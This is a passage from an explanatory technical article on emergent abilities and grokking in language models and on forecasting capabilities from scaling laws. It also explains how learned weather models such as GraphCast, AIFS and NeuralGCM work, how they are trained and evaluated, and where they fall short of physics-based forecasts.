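Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the way researchers score the answers creates most of these jumps. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

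| Chance of getting each token right | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Average number of tokens right | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9.9 |
| Whole answers right | 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 90% |

As per-token accuracy rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the number of correct tokens rises by about a quarter, but the share of perfect answers rises eightfold. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets half of its tokens right would usually score zero on 100 questions, as if it had no ability.

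When Schaeffer and colleagues counted the wrong digits in GPT-3's sums instead of requiring a perfect answer, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

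This explains the shape of many curves, but a person who needs a correct sum still needs every digit to be right. Wei and colleagues had also noticed that the loss on six emergent tasks improved in small models whose scores were still near chance, but they pointed out that this improvement did not let them predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

### Jumps that survive a smooth measure

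Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. They trained models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss got about the same scores on 12 tests, whatever their size or amount of training data. On eight tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, including MMLU and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. That threshold applies only to this training text and this way of dividing it into tokens.

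Du and colleagues still found a threshold on MMLU when they measured the probability of the correct answer, which can change smoothly. The Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, did improve before the threshold, but it can improve without the model getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With four options, a model that can't tell them apart improves its average score from 1.5 to 0.75 if it gives each option 25% instead of putting all its confidence in a random one. This weakens one argument against emergence, because Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to show that LaMDA's jumps disappear.

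Chance can also produce a jump. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers on addition with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit addition. Networks of the same size, trained from different random starting points, fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. Larger networks were more likely to succeed. If the chances of success at four sizes are 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%, one run at each size will often show two failures followed by two successes, which looks like a sudden jump even though the chances rise gradually.

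The two groups remained when the team scored each answer by its highest loss on any token. The team also found two groups after resetting the last layers of a 500-million-parameter language model 80 times and retraining it each time on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, nearly every run scored close to zero. With 10%, the runs split into two groups, and above 20% they all did about as well as guessing or better. But most of this difference came from learning to answer in the required format, which is a much smaller achievement than learning the 57 subjects.

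### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found a jump within a single training run. They trained small transformers on part of a table of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Modulo 97, for example, 90 + 20 is 13. Each network received the numbers as unrelated symbols, so it had to infer the missing entries from the pattern of the others.

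In their best-known run, the network learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. It fitted nearly all of its training examples within 1,000 steps but did little better than guessing on the other half until about step 100,000. Its accuracy there then rose to nearly perfect by about step 1,000,000. The team called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. On a related task, when the training set was between 25% and 30% of the table, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose together. On a more complicated formula, the networks never generalised within the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

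### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a one-layer transformer had learned after grokking addition modulo 113. The transformer turns each number into a rotation. With 113 steps in a full circle, each step is about 3.19°. To add 100 and 50, it combines rotations of 318.6° and 159.3°. Together they make 477.9°, which is the same as 117.9°, or 37 steps. This is the correct answer, since 150 − 113 = 37.

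The network does this in three steps:

1. It represents each input a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number.
2. It combines the two inputs using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the matching identity for the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct answer.

The network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added their scores. With one value, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998, too close to separate reliably. With all five weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

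Removing any of these five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. This is good evidence that the network uses the algorithm. Other networks may not, because changes to the training settings can produce different mechanisms, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes.

Knowing the algorithm allowed Nanda and colleagues to look for it earlier in training. They measured the loss using only the five frequencies, and the loss on the training examples without them:

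| Passes through the data | Ordinary losses | Changes inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | The network memorises its examples |
| 1,400–9,400 | Both stay flat | The rotation algorithm develops and gradually takes over |
| 9,400–14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly | The memorised answers disappear |

The network had therefore made steady progress for about 8,000 passes before this showed in its test loss. But the researchers needed the five frequencies to make these measurements, and they found those frequencies only after training, so they could not have used the measurements to predict when the jump would come.

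### Why does generalisation take so long?

One explanation is weight decay. Once the network has memorised its examples, the training loss is tiny and hardly changes the parameters, but weight decay keeps shrinking them. The rotation algorithm produces the right answers with smaller weights than memorisation does, so it gradually replaces memorisation. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes this as a competition between two families of circuits. This account also explains the effect of dataset size, since memorising more examples requires larger weights, whereas the rotation algorithm is the same for any number of examples.

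Weight decay is slow. At the strength Nanda and colleagues used, decay alone would take about 700 steps to halve a weight, and at a tenth of that strength it would take ten times as long. Their networks took much longer to grok with weaker decay and never did so without some form of regularisation. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) also traced the delay to the size of the weights. Networks with large weights can fit the training data, but only those with weights in a narrower range do well on new data. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on images and text and to eliminate it on arithmetic.

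However, Power and colleagues' million-step run used no weight decay, so weight decay can't be the only cause. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent Toward the Rich Learning Regime* (2026) summarises an alternative by Tanishq Kumar and colleagues, in which the network first fits its examples with nearly fixed features (the "lazy" regime), then generalises when it begins to learn new ones.

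Modular addition shows why fixed features would fail. When the numbers are given to a very wide network as unrelated symbols, its initial features make two pairs similar only if they share a number. But two pairs that share exactly one number never have the same sum, so one pair's sum doesn't help predict the other's. The network has to learn features that place the numbers around a circle. The two explanations overlap, because large weights can make training lazy and weight decay shrinks those weights.

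*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) also found grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes, which don't learn features in this sense. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) argues that earlier work described the delay and the final circuits but did not settle why grokking takes so long.

### Does grokking happen in large language models?

Developers usually train a large model on most of its text only once, so it doesn't spend thousands of passes memorising a small table. It can still improve suddenly on particular kinds of text without a visible jump in its average loss. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) grouped examples whose losses changed in similar ways and found that such breakthroughs are frequent. But a sudden improvement counts as grokking only if the network had already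 fitted the relevant training examples.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten snapshots of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They report "local" grokking, in which the loss on a group of training texts levels off and accuracy on similar test questions rises later. The delay was longer for texts that the model learned later. They found no moment when the whole model began to generalise.

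This evidence is weak. Li and colleagues grouped test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently correctly, so each group's accuracy was bound to jump. They also fine-tuned every snapshot of the model before testing it. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues object that this makes it unclear whether pretraining alone caused the effect.

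Muckatira and colleagues tested whether models with 35 to 130 million parameters gave a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. They divided the sentence pairs by whether the key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. For five kinds of grammar, the models reached 80% accuracy earlier on pairs whose key phrase had appeared than on the others. A sixth kind showed no delay. Random divisions of the same sizes rarely produced such large delays, but this comparison doesn't rule out that phrases found in the training text are simply more common and easier.

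These models needed fewer than 2,000 steps to generalise, and they were still far from fitting all their training text. The results are evidence of delayed generalisation in particular skills, but nobody has shown a large language model memorising its data and then suddenly generalising as the arithmetic networks did.

### Can we predict the order and the timing?

Different models learn skills in a similar order. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 simple tasks at many points in training. The models learned copying first and multi-step arithmetic late. They usually learned a combined task, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then writing it in capitals, after its parts. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81, but the agreement disappeared when success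 was defined relative to each model's own best score.

They also predicted how a model's accuracy on a combined task would change during training, with an average R² of 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. The predictions required an already trained model because they used its results on other tasks and its internal representations of all the tasks.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) used an early internal sign to predict when induction heads would form in individual training runs, and the predictions passed a preregistered blind test. The method works because researchers know which circuit to look for, which they don't for most abilities.

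### From a predicted loss to a predicted score

To forecast a score before training a model, engineers can use a scaling law to predict its loss, then use results from smaller models to convert the loss into a score. The conversion causes most of the trouble. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem on multiple-choice tests to the wrong answers. A model can give the right answer a higher probability than before and still lose the point:

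| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 1% | 3% |
| Probability of the likeliest wrong answer | 0.5% | 4% |
| Score | 1 | 0 |

On a set of school science questions, the log probability of the right answer closely tracked computing power for about 90% of the questions. Dividing the probability of the right answer by the total for all the listed options lowered that share to about 40%, and scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered it further. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires predicting the probability the model gives to each wrong option, which the average loss on text doesn't measure.

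Published results on predictability vary widely. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that task scores closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of the cases they reviewed, and that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could reverse or remove the trend. Forecasts work better when engineers change only the scale. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites recent evidence that accuracy then often follows a power law in computing power. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that a single curve related loss to average score across models of different sizes trained with different ways of stretching limited data.

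The most accurate forecasts use results from the training run itself. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a network to extend a model's accuracy curve from the model's scores so far and its losses on individual tokens. The average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used the first 80,000 steps of a 7-billion-parameter model's training to predict its accuracy after 1.4 million steps. A measure based on expert solutions to each task gave better forecasts than the average loss or the amount of computing power. Neither study shows that forecasts made before training could be as accurate.

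Abilities that appear only past a threshold remain the hardest to predict. In Du and colleagues' experiments, models with losses of 2.6, 2.4 and 2.3 would all score about 25% on MMLU, so nobody could tell from those scores that a model with a loss of 2.0 would do better. Researchers can instead measure the probability that small models assign to a correct written solution, which rises well before their scores do. But researchers still need some models that have passed the threshold to learn what score a given probability corresponds to.

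The way people use a model can also change its score after training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. It adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are and can't yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

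## How can a network forecast the weather without being given the equations?

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes. It uses the laws of fluid motion and heat to calculate how wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each box will change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the day of the forecast. It uses approximate formulas for processes smaller than a box, such as individual clouds. Halving the width of the boxes takes about eight times as much computing power. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (Shipway, Bain and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to Vilhelm Bjerknes in 1904 and dates the first computer forecast to 1950.

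A learned weather model replaces these equations with a network. Engineers train the network on past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere about six hours later from its state now. For a ten-day forecast, they run the network 40 times, using each output as the next input.

In a simplified case, a steady west wind of 5 metres per second blows along a line of weather stations 108 km apart. In six hours it carries the air one station to the east. A physics-based model would calculate this from the wind speed. Linear regression on past temperatures would find the same rule by giving a weight of 1 to the station's western neighbour and 0 to all the others. Real winds vary, so the weights have to depend on the weather itself, which requires a nonlinear function such as a neural network.

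### GraphCast in detail

Most learned models train on ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ERA5 combines observations with short forecasts from a physics-based model into a complete hourly record of the global atmosphere.

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that Google DeepMind trained on this record. Its grid has 721 × 1,440 = 1,038,240 points, about 28 km apart at the equator. Each point has five surface variables, such as temperature and rainfall, and six others, such as wind and humidity, at each of 37 heights. That makes 227 numbers per point and about 236 million per state of the atmosphere. The model takes two states six hours apart, plus known facts such as the time of day, the incoming sunlight and whether a point is on land.

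GraphCast makes each six-hour forecast in three stages:

1. An encoder combines the numbers from nearby grid points at each of 40,962 nodes, which are spread evenly over the globe.
2. Sixteen layers pass information between connected nodes. In each layer, a small network calculates a message for every connection from the two nodes it joins. A second small network then updates each node, using the sum of the messages that reach it.
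3. A decoder turns the results back into numbers on the grid. These are the predicted changes, which GraphCast adds to the current state.

To place the nodes, GraphCast starts with an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, and divides every triangle into four, six times in a row. It keeps the connections from every stage, so they range from about 120 km to about 7,000 km long. Each layer uses the same two small networks everywhere on the globe, so the whole model has only 36.7 million parameters.

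The loss is the squared error, with more weight on the dense lower atmosphere. Training began with 300,000 updates on single six-hour steps. For another 11,000 updates, the network forecast up to 12 steps (three days) ahead, using its own outputs as inputs. Training took about four weeks on 32 chips. The finished model makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, whereas ECMWF's physics-based system takes about an hour on a cluster of 11,664 processor cores.

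Lam and colleagues tested GraphCast on weather from 2018, which they had kept out of training, and compared it with HRES, ECMWF's most detailed single forecast. GraphCast had the lower root-mean-square error on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and forecast length. HRES did better mainly in the stratosphere, which had little weight in GraphCast's loss.

### Why squared error blurs a forecast

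Suppose a storm will hit either town A or town B, with equal probability, and raise the wind there by 20 metres per second. The table adds up the expected squared error over the two towns:

| Forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| The full storm at A | 400 |
| No storm | 400 |
| A half-strength storm at both | 200 |

A forecast of the full storm at A is perfect half the time. Otherwise it is penalized for both the false alarm at A and the missed storm at B, for a total error of 800. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the conditional mean, a weak storm at both towns, which can't happen. Absolute error has a different fault. If the storm were equally likely to hit any one of three towns, the best forecast would be no storm anywhere, because each town stays calm two times out of three.

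The same reasoning shows how much detail disappears. Let Y be the strength of some weather pattern and X the starting state. Then

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)].

A perfect squared-error forecast is E[Y | X], so it keeps only the predictable part of the variance. If 90% of the variance in patterns 200 km across is unpredictable five days ahead, the forecast maps contain only the other 10% of the variance at that scale. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) works this out scale by scale for patterns on a sphere. Of the ten learned models it compares, all those trained on squared error lost small-scale detail.

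Blurring could have given GraphCast an unfair advantage over HRES, whose equations don't blur. So Lam and colleagues blurred each forecast by the amount that minimised its errors, and GraphCast was still more accurate in 88.0% of the comparisons. But a blurred map is a poor guide to a storm's strength.

A different loss can restore much of the detail. Christopher Subich and colleagues retrained GraphCast with a loss that measures errors in the strength of patterns at each scale separately from errors in their position. Garg and colleagues report that this improved GraphCast's effective resolution from 1,250 km to 160 km, with the same network and data.

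### Training on many possible futures

A single sharp forecast still has to put the storm in one place. Weather services therefore also run ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show a range of possible outcomes. The usual measure of their quality is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For M forecasts x₁, …, x_M and an outcome y, it is

CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xⱼ − y| − (1/2M²) Σ Σ |xⱼ − xₖ|,

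where the double sum covers all pairs of forecasts and lower scores are better. The first term penalises distance from the outcome, and the second rewards spread. At town A, 50 identical forecasts of a half-strength storm score 10 whatever happens. If 25 forecasts have the full storm there and 25 have none, the first term is still 10, but the second subtracts 5. The sharp forecasts therefore get the better score.

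Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, used a version of this score to train ECMWF's learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). During training, they ran two or four copies of the model from the same starting state, gave each copy different random numbers, and adjusted the score for the small number of copies. The trained model can make as many different forecasts as needed. Its forecasts showed no visible blurring even after ten days, while those from the version trained on squared error steadily lost detail.

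The score treats each location separately, so it doesn't measure whether the forecasts get the relationship between locations right. An ensemble would score just as well at A and B if half its forecasts had storms in both towns and the other half had storms in neither. Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 therefore also applies the CRPS to wave patterns that span the globe.

GenCast, from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model that turns random noise into one possible next state of the atmosphere, guided by the two previous states. Different noise gives a different forecast. Each time step takes many passes through the network, whereas AIFS-CRPS needs one.

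The main models also differ in design, as Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, and Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, describe:

| Model | Design | Forecast interval | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | Graph network | 6 hours | Squared error |
| Pangu-Weather (Huawei) | Transformer | 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours | Absolute error |
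| GenCast | Diffusion with a transformer | 12 hours | Noise removal |
| AIFS ensemble | Transformer with a graph encoder and decoder | 6 hours | CRPS |
| FourCastNet 3 | Local and global wave operations | 6 hours | CRPS on points and waves |
| NeuralGCM ensemble (Google) | Physics solver plus network | 1 hour | CRPS on points and waves |

Pangu-Weather uses four networks, each for a different forecast interval. Combining them keeps the number of steps low, so a 31-hour forecast takes one step each of 24, 6 and 1 hours. NeuralGCM solves the equations for large-scale flow and uses a network for processes too small for its grid, so it is given some of the physics.

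### How good are they, and who uses them?

Lang and colleagues compared AIFS-CRPS with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on forecasts from February to September 2024. The learned model's scores were 5% to 20% better for most variables above the surface, but sometimes worse at the highest levels. Its rainfall forecasts were better up to about eight days ahead and worse after that. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found that two learned models in operational use had a larger relative advantage over the same physics-based ensemble near tropical cyclones than worldwide.

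ECMWF began running AIFS operationally in February 2025 and added an ensemble version that July. In December 2025 the US weather agency, NOAA, introduced a global model it had developed from GraphCast. Both agencies run these models alongside their physics-based ones. Shipway and colleagues at Britain's Met Office wrote in May 2026 that most operational forecasts still came from physics-based models and that most learned models remained research projects.

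### Why are 57,000 examples enough?

Sampled every six hours, the years 1979 to 2017 provide only about 57,000 states, each with 236 million values. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that forecasting from data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records.

That estimate assumed analogue forecasting, which looks for a past state that closely resembles today's and predicts that the same weather will follow. Close matches for the whole atmosphere are extremely rare. If two states had 30 independent features and a one-in-ten chance of matching on each, finding a match on all of them would take about 10³⁰ states.

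A network can instead learn rules that apply to small regions. Suppose the line has 100 weather stations. If each station's next temperature could depend on all 100 current temperatures in its own way, the network would have 10,000 weights, and determining them would take at least 100 pairs of consecutive maps. If each station's next temperature depends only on the current temperatures there and at its two neighbours, and the same rule applies everywhere, the network has three weights. A single pair of maps gives 100 equations, which is more than enough to determine them.

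By this reasoning, GraphCast's 57,000 states contain about 2.3 billion local examples, one for each node in each state. Many of these are nearly identical, because weather is similar at neighbouring places and times. If we count only one example per million square kilometres every three days, about 2.4 million remain. Counting the whole globe as one example every three days would leave fewer than 5,000.

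There is some evidence for each half of this explanation. On locality, *Learning dynamical systems with hit-and-run random feature maps* (2025) found that models limited to nearby inputs far outperformed unrestricted ones on test systems with many variables. But the weather isn't strictly local. When Lam and colleagues removed GraphCast's long connections, its forecasts got worse for nearly all variables, and it no longer beat HRES on large-scale pressure patterns in the first five days. With only the short connections, information could travel about 1,900 km (16 × 120 km) in a six-hour step. A wind of 30 metres per second carries air only about 650 km in that time, but pressure waves travel much faster. The long connections may also help simply by making training easier.

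Networks seem able to use the same rules across the atmosphere. Pangu-Weather originally had separate attention parameters for different latitudes and heights, but Garg and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which these proved unnecessary, and a simpler network trained faster and made smaller errors. Networks also seem to transfer what they learn between regions. GraphCast and AIFS forecast Dubai's record 2024 rainfall up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the regional maximum in their training data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports the explanation that similar storms had occurred in other regions.

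However, GraphCast doesn't treat all locations alike. It receives each node's latitude as an input. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) also found internal features that respond to a node's position in the mesh, often regardless of the weather there.

### Is six hours of weather easy to predict?

The atmosphere changes fairly smoothly over six hours, so the network only has to learn a modest correction to the current state. Yu and colleagues found that GraphCast and another model, SFNO, worked well even with a single processing layer, and that wide networks did better than deep ones of similar size. They infer that the weather six hours ahead is close to a linear function of the current weather. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a one-layer GraphCast still contains nonlinear functions, so a purely linear model would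 be a better test.

Smoothness also doesn't guarantee that shorter steps give better forecasts. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each of Pangu-Weather's networks on its own, the 24-hour network's forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for 9.3 days, while the one-hour network's stayed useful for only 2.0 days.

They think the longer step helps because it leaves out fast, small-scale motions, whose errors grow quickly and spread to larger scales. A network trained without these motions can still learn their average effect on the large-scale weather. They tested this on a simple mathematical system with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. When forecasting the slow variables, networks trained on all the variables at very short steps made errors about seven times as large as networks trained only on the slow variables at steps ten times as long. The Pangu-Weather result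 is less clear evidence for this explanation, because the one-hour network takes 24 times as many steps as the 24-hour network and each step adds error.

### Fewer dimensions than grid points

Garg and colleagues argue that learned forecasts are possible because the atmosphere's long-term behaviour occupies far fewer dimensions than the number of values on its grid. They cite estimates of 20 to 50 dimensions for large-scale weather but say the true number is probably much larger once smaller motions are included. Even 30 dimensions would be too many for analogue forecasting because of the curse of dimensionality, so low dimension can be only part of the explanation.

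Experiments with less data suggest that many of the recorded states are redundant. In *Data-Efficient Ensemble Weather Forecasting with Diffusion Models*, Valencia, Liu and Cui (2025) found that a model trained on 20% of their data, sampled across the whole period, did about as well as one trained on all of it. Lam and colleagues found little benefit from adding data from 1959 to 1978. But observations from those years are sparser, so more data of modern quality might still help.

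### The physics in the training data

Learned models receive physics indirectly. A physics-based model fills the gaps between the observations in ERA5, so the network trains on complete and largely consistent states instead of scattered measurements. Observations also correct that model's estimates, so the network learns from more than the model's own forecasts. This may be how GraphCast could beat HRES after training on data made with an earlier version of the model behind HRES.

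After training, the network still depends on a physics-based system to estimate each forecast's starting state from the latest observations. Lang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that systems working directly from observations did not yet outperform this approach. Raw observations are patchy and vary in quality, so this doesn't prove that the physics is essential.

### What the scaling studies measure

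Yu and colleagues trained five weather models at different sizes, using more than 430,000 hours of GPU time. The loss fell as a power of the amount of data processed, with exponents from 0.34 for SFNO to 0.51 for Microsoft's Aurora, so processing ten times as much data divided the loss by between 2.2 and 3.2. But they counted a weather state again each time a network trained on it, so these exponents mostly describe the benefit of longer training and can't be used to work out how many years of weather a model needs.

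*On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (2026) studied transformers trained on single six-hour steps. *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (2026) notes that this leaves out the errors that build up over a long forecast.

No theory predicts a learned model's accuracy from the equations of the atmosphere and the number of recorded states. Hassanzadeh and colleagues list as an open problem a theoretical law relating accuracy to the amount of training data. Researchers could still measure how much each explanation contributes by training the same network, with and without shared rules and long connections, on 5, 10, 20 and 40 years of weather. If shared rules are the main reason that 57,000 states are enough, a network without them should need many more years of data to reach the same accuracy.

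## Have learned weather models learned the physics?

An accurate forecast doesn't prove that a network has learned how the atmosphere works. The transformer trained on planetary orbits, for example, predicted positions almost perfectly without learning Newton's law of gravity. So researchers also test weather models on artificial disturbances, tiny changes to the starting state and record-breaking weather, and look for physical quantities in the numbers inside the networks.

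### Artificial disturbances

Outside the tropics, the Earth's rotation deflects moving air until it blows along lines of equal pressure instead of straight from high pressure to low. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) checked whether Pangu-Weather had learned this balance. They started it from an atmosphere at rest and changed only the pressure pattern, so there was no wind to balance the change. Over about six hours, the model produced the balancing wind.

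It passed three other tests. A steady heat source in the tropics produced the winds and waves that theory predicts. A small disturbance on the average winter jet stream over the North Pacific grew into storms with fronts, and another local disturbance became a hurricane.

These experiments did not resemble the training data, so a method that looked for similar past weather maps would have found no close match. The network must have learned rules that still work in new combinations. But a response can look realistic and still be wrong in detail. *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) describes a Pangu-Weather forecast of Hurricane Lee, a major storm that September, that was unrealistically noisy and made the storm too weak.

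Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) tested NeuralGCM, the hybrid of a physics solver and a network, in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*. They started its forecasts from 526 winter storms over the western North Pacific. For four days, the model's average pressure pattern about 5.5 km up had a correlation above 0.8 with the observed pattern. But by the third day, the model overestimated the storms' strength and size by 50% to 63%. It also reproduced the main effects of El Niño on distant regions, but exaggerated how much they differ from the effects of La Niña.

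They then ran two experiments, with the oceans 2°C and 4°C warmer everywhere. In most regions, sea surface temperature rarely varies by more than 2°C from year to year, so the 4°C change goes beyond the training data. The table gives the global response per degree of ocean warming. The NeuralGCM values are averages over both experiments, and those for the physics-based climate models come from the 4°C experiment alone.

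| | NeuralGCM | Physics-based models |
|---|---|---|
| Warming of the air near the surface | 0.86°C | 1.05°C |
| Increase in rain and snow | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| Shift of the southern jet stream | 0.64° of latitude towards the equator | 0.38° towards the pole |

NeuralGCM also cooled parts of the stratosphere far too much. In recent decades the stratosphere has cooled while the surface warmed, mainly because of ozone loss and rising carbon dioxide. NeuralGCM receives neither gas as an input, so Chen, Leung and colleagues think it learned the correlation and wrongly cools the stratosphere in response to warmer oceans. Its successes are also weaker evidence about what a network can learn, because the physics solver computes the large-scale flow.

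### The missing butterfly effect

In the atmosphere, small errors grow faster than large ones, and this limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. Suppose a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches some threshold. If errors always took two days to double, a starting error 1,000 times smaller would extend the forecast by 20 days, and better measurements could extend it without limit. But if the last doubling takes two days, the one before it one day, the one before that half a day, and so on, the total is

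2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 days,

however small the starting error. Meteorologists call this limit the butterfly effect.

Tobias Selz and George Craig showed in 2023 that Pangu-Weather doesn't reproduce the butterfly effect. Very small differences between starting states grew at a slow, steady rate in the model. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same in other learned models, while in physics-based models such differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. With differences as large as today's measurement errors, the two kinds of model behaved alike, so the flaw matters little for everyday forecasts.

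Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the flaw to training data that leave out fast, small-scale motions. When they ran Pangu-Weather's one-hour network continuously, small differences grew rapidly, as they should, but in the 24-hour network they did not. This evidence is inconclusive because the one-hour network also produced more small-scale variation than is physically possible. Stronger evidence comes from their simple mathematical system, where networks trained on all the variables at short time steps showed rapid error growth, even though they used the same squared-error loss as the networks that lacked it.

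They also trained networks to predict the weather backwards in time. A physics-based model can't do this because friction and mixing erase small differences, and running the equations backwards makes tiny errors grow very quickly. Yet a network's predictions of the past stayed useful for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for forecasts. Despite appearances, this is consistent with the second law of thermodynamics, because a network can estimate the most likely past from the present without reversing the equations, much as a person can guess where a storm came from. The result shows that a network can make skilful predictions without following the equations step by step.

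### Energy at different scales

In the atmosphere, energy on balance passes from smaller eddies to larger ones. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning*, checked whether four ensemble models reproduce this transfer. They ran 50 five-day forecasts with each model, all starting on 26 June 2021, and measured how much of the wind's energy was in patterns of each size. They compared the results with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble:

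| Model | Energy at small scales | Change in that energy after 4.5 days |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | Used as the reference | Falls |
| NeuralGCM | Too low | Falls, but by less |
| FourCastNet 3 | Realistic | Stays about the same |
| GenCast and AIFS | Realistic | Rises |

The purely learned models therefore produce maps with realistic detail, but energy doesn't pass from that detail to larger patterns as expected. In NeuralGCM, energy moves in the right direction, but patterns smaller than about 600 km have too little of it. This may be partly because its training loss excluded patterns smaller than about 500 km.

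The comparison covers one starting date and measures the transfer only indirectly. Energy at small scales can also fall because of friction, or because noise in the starting state fades.

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues also conclude that the learned ensembles poorly reproduce the rapid growth of small errors. For patterns about 400 km across, however, their experiment tests this only in NeuralGCM, because in the other three models the variance between forecasts was already near its maximum at the first time step. In NeuralGCM, the variance started at less than a tenth of that level and did not grow.

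### Record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, a transformer from a team in Shanghai. They counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than every ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and calendar month. Land areas had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. One heatwave can account for many of these, because each grid point and time counts separately.

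Across all the weather of 2020, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, ECMWF's detailed physics-based forecast. But for record-breaking weather, HRES did better at almost every forecast length, especially in the first few days. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

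Testing forecasts only on days that turned out extreme can be misleading, because a forecaster who predicted a heat record every day would never miss one. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted false alarms, and HRES still did better. They then compared errors in cases where both HRES and GraphCast had predicted a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES had smaller errors there too.

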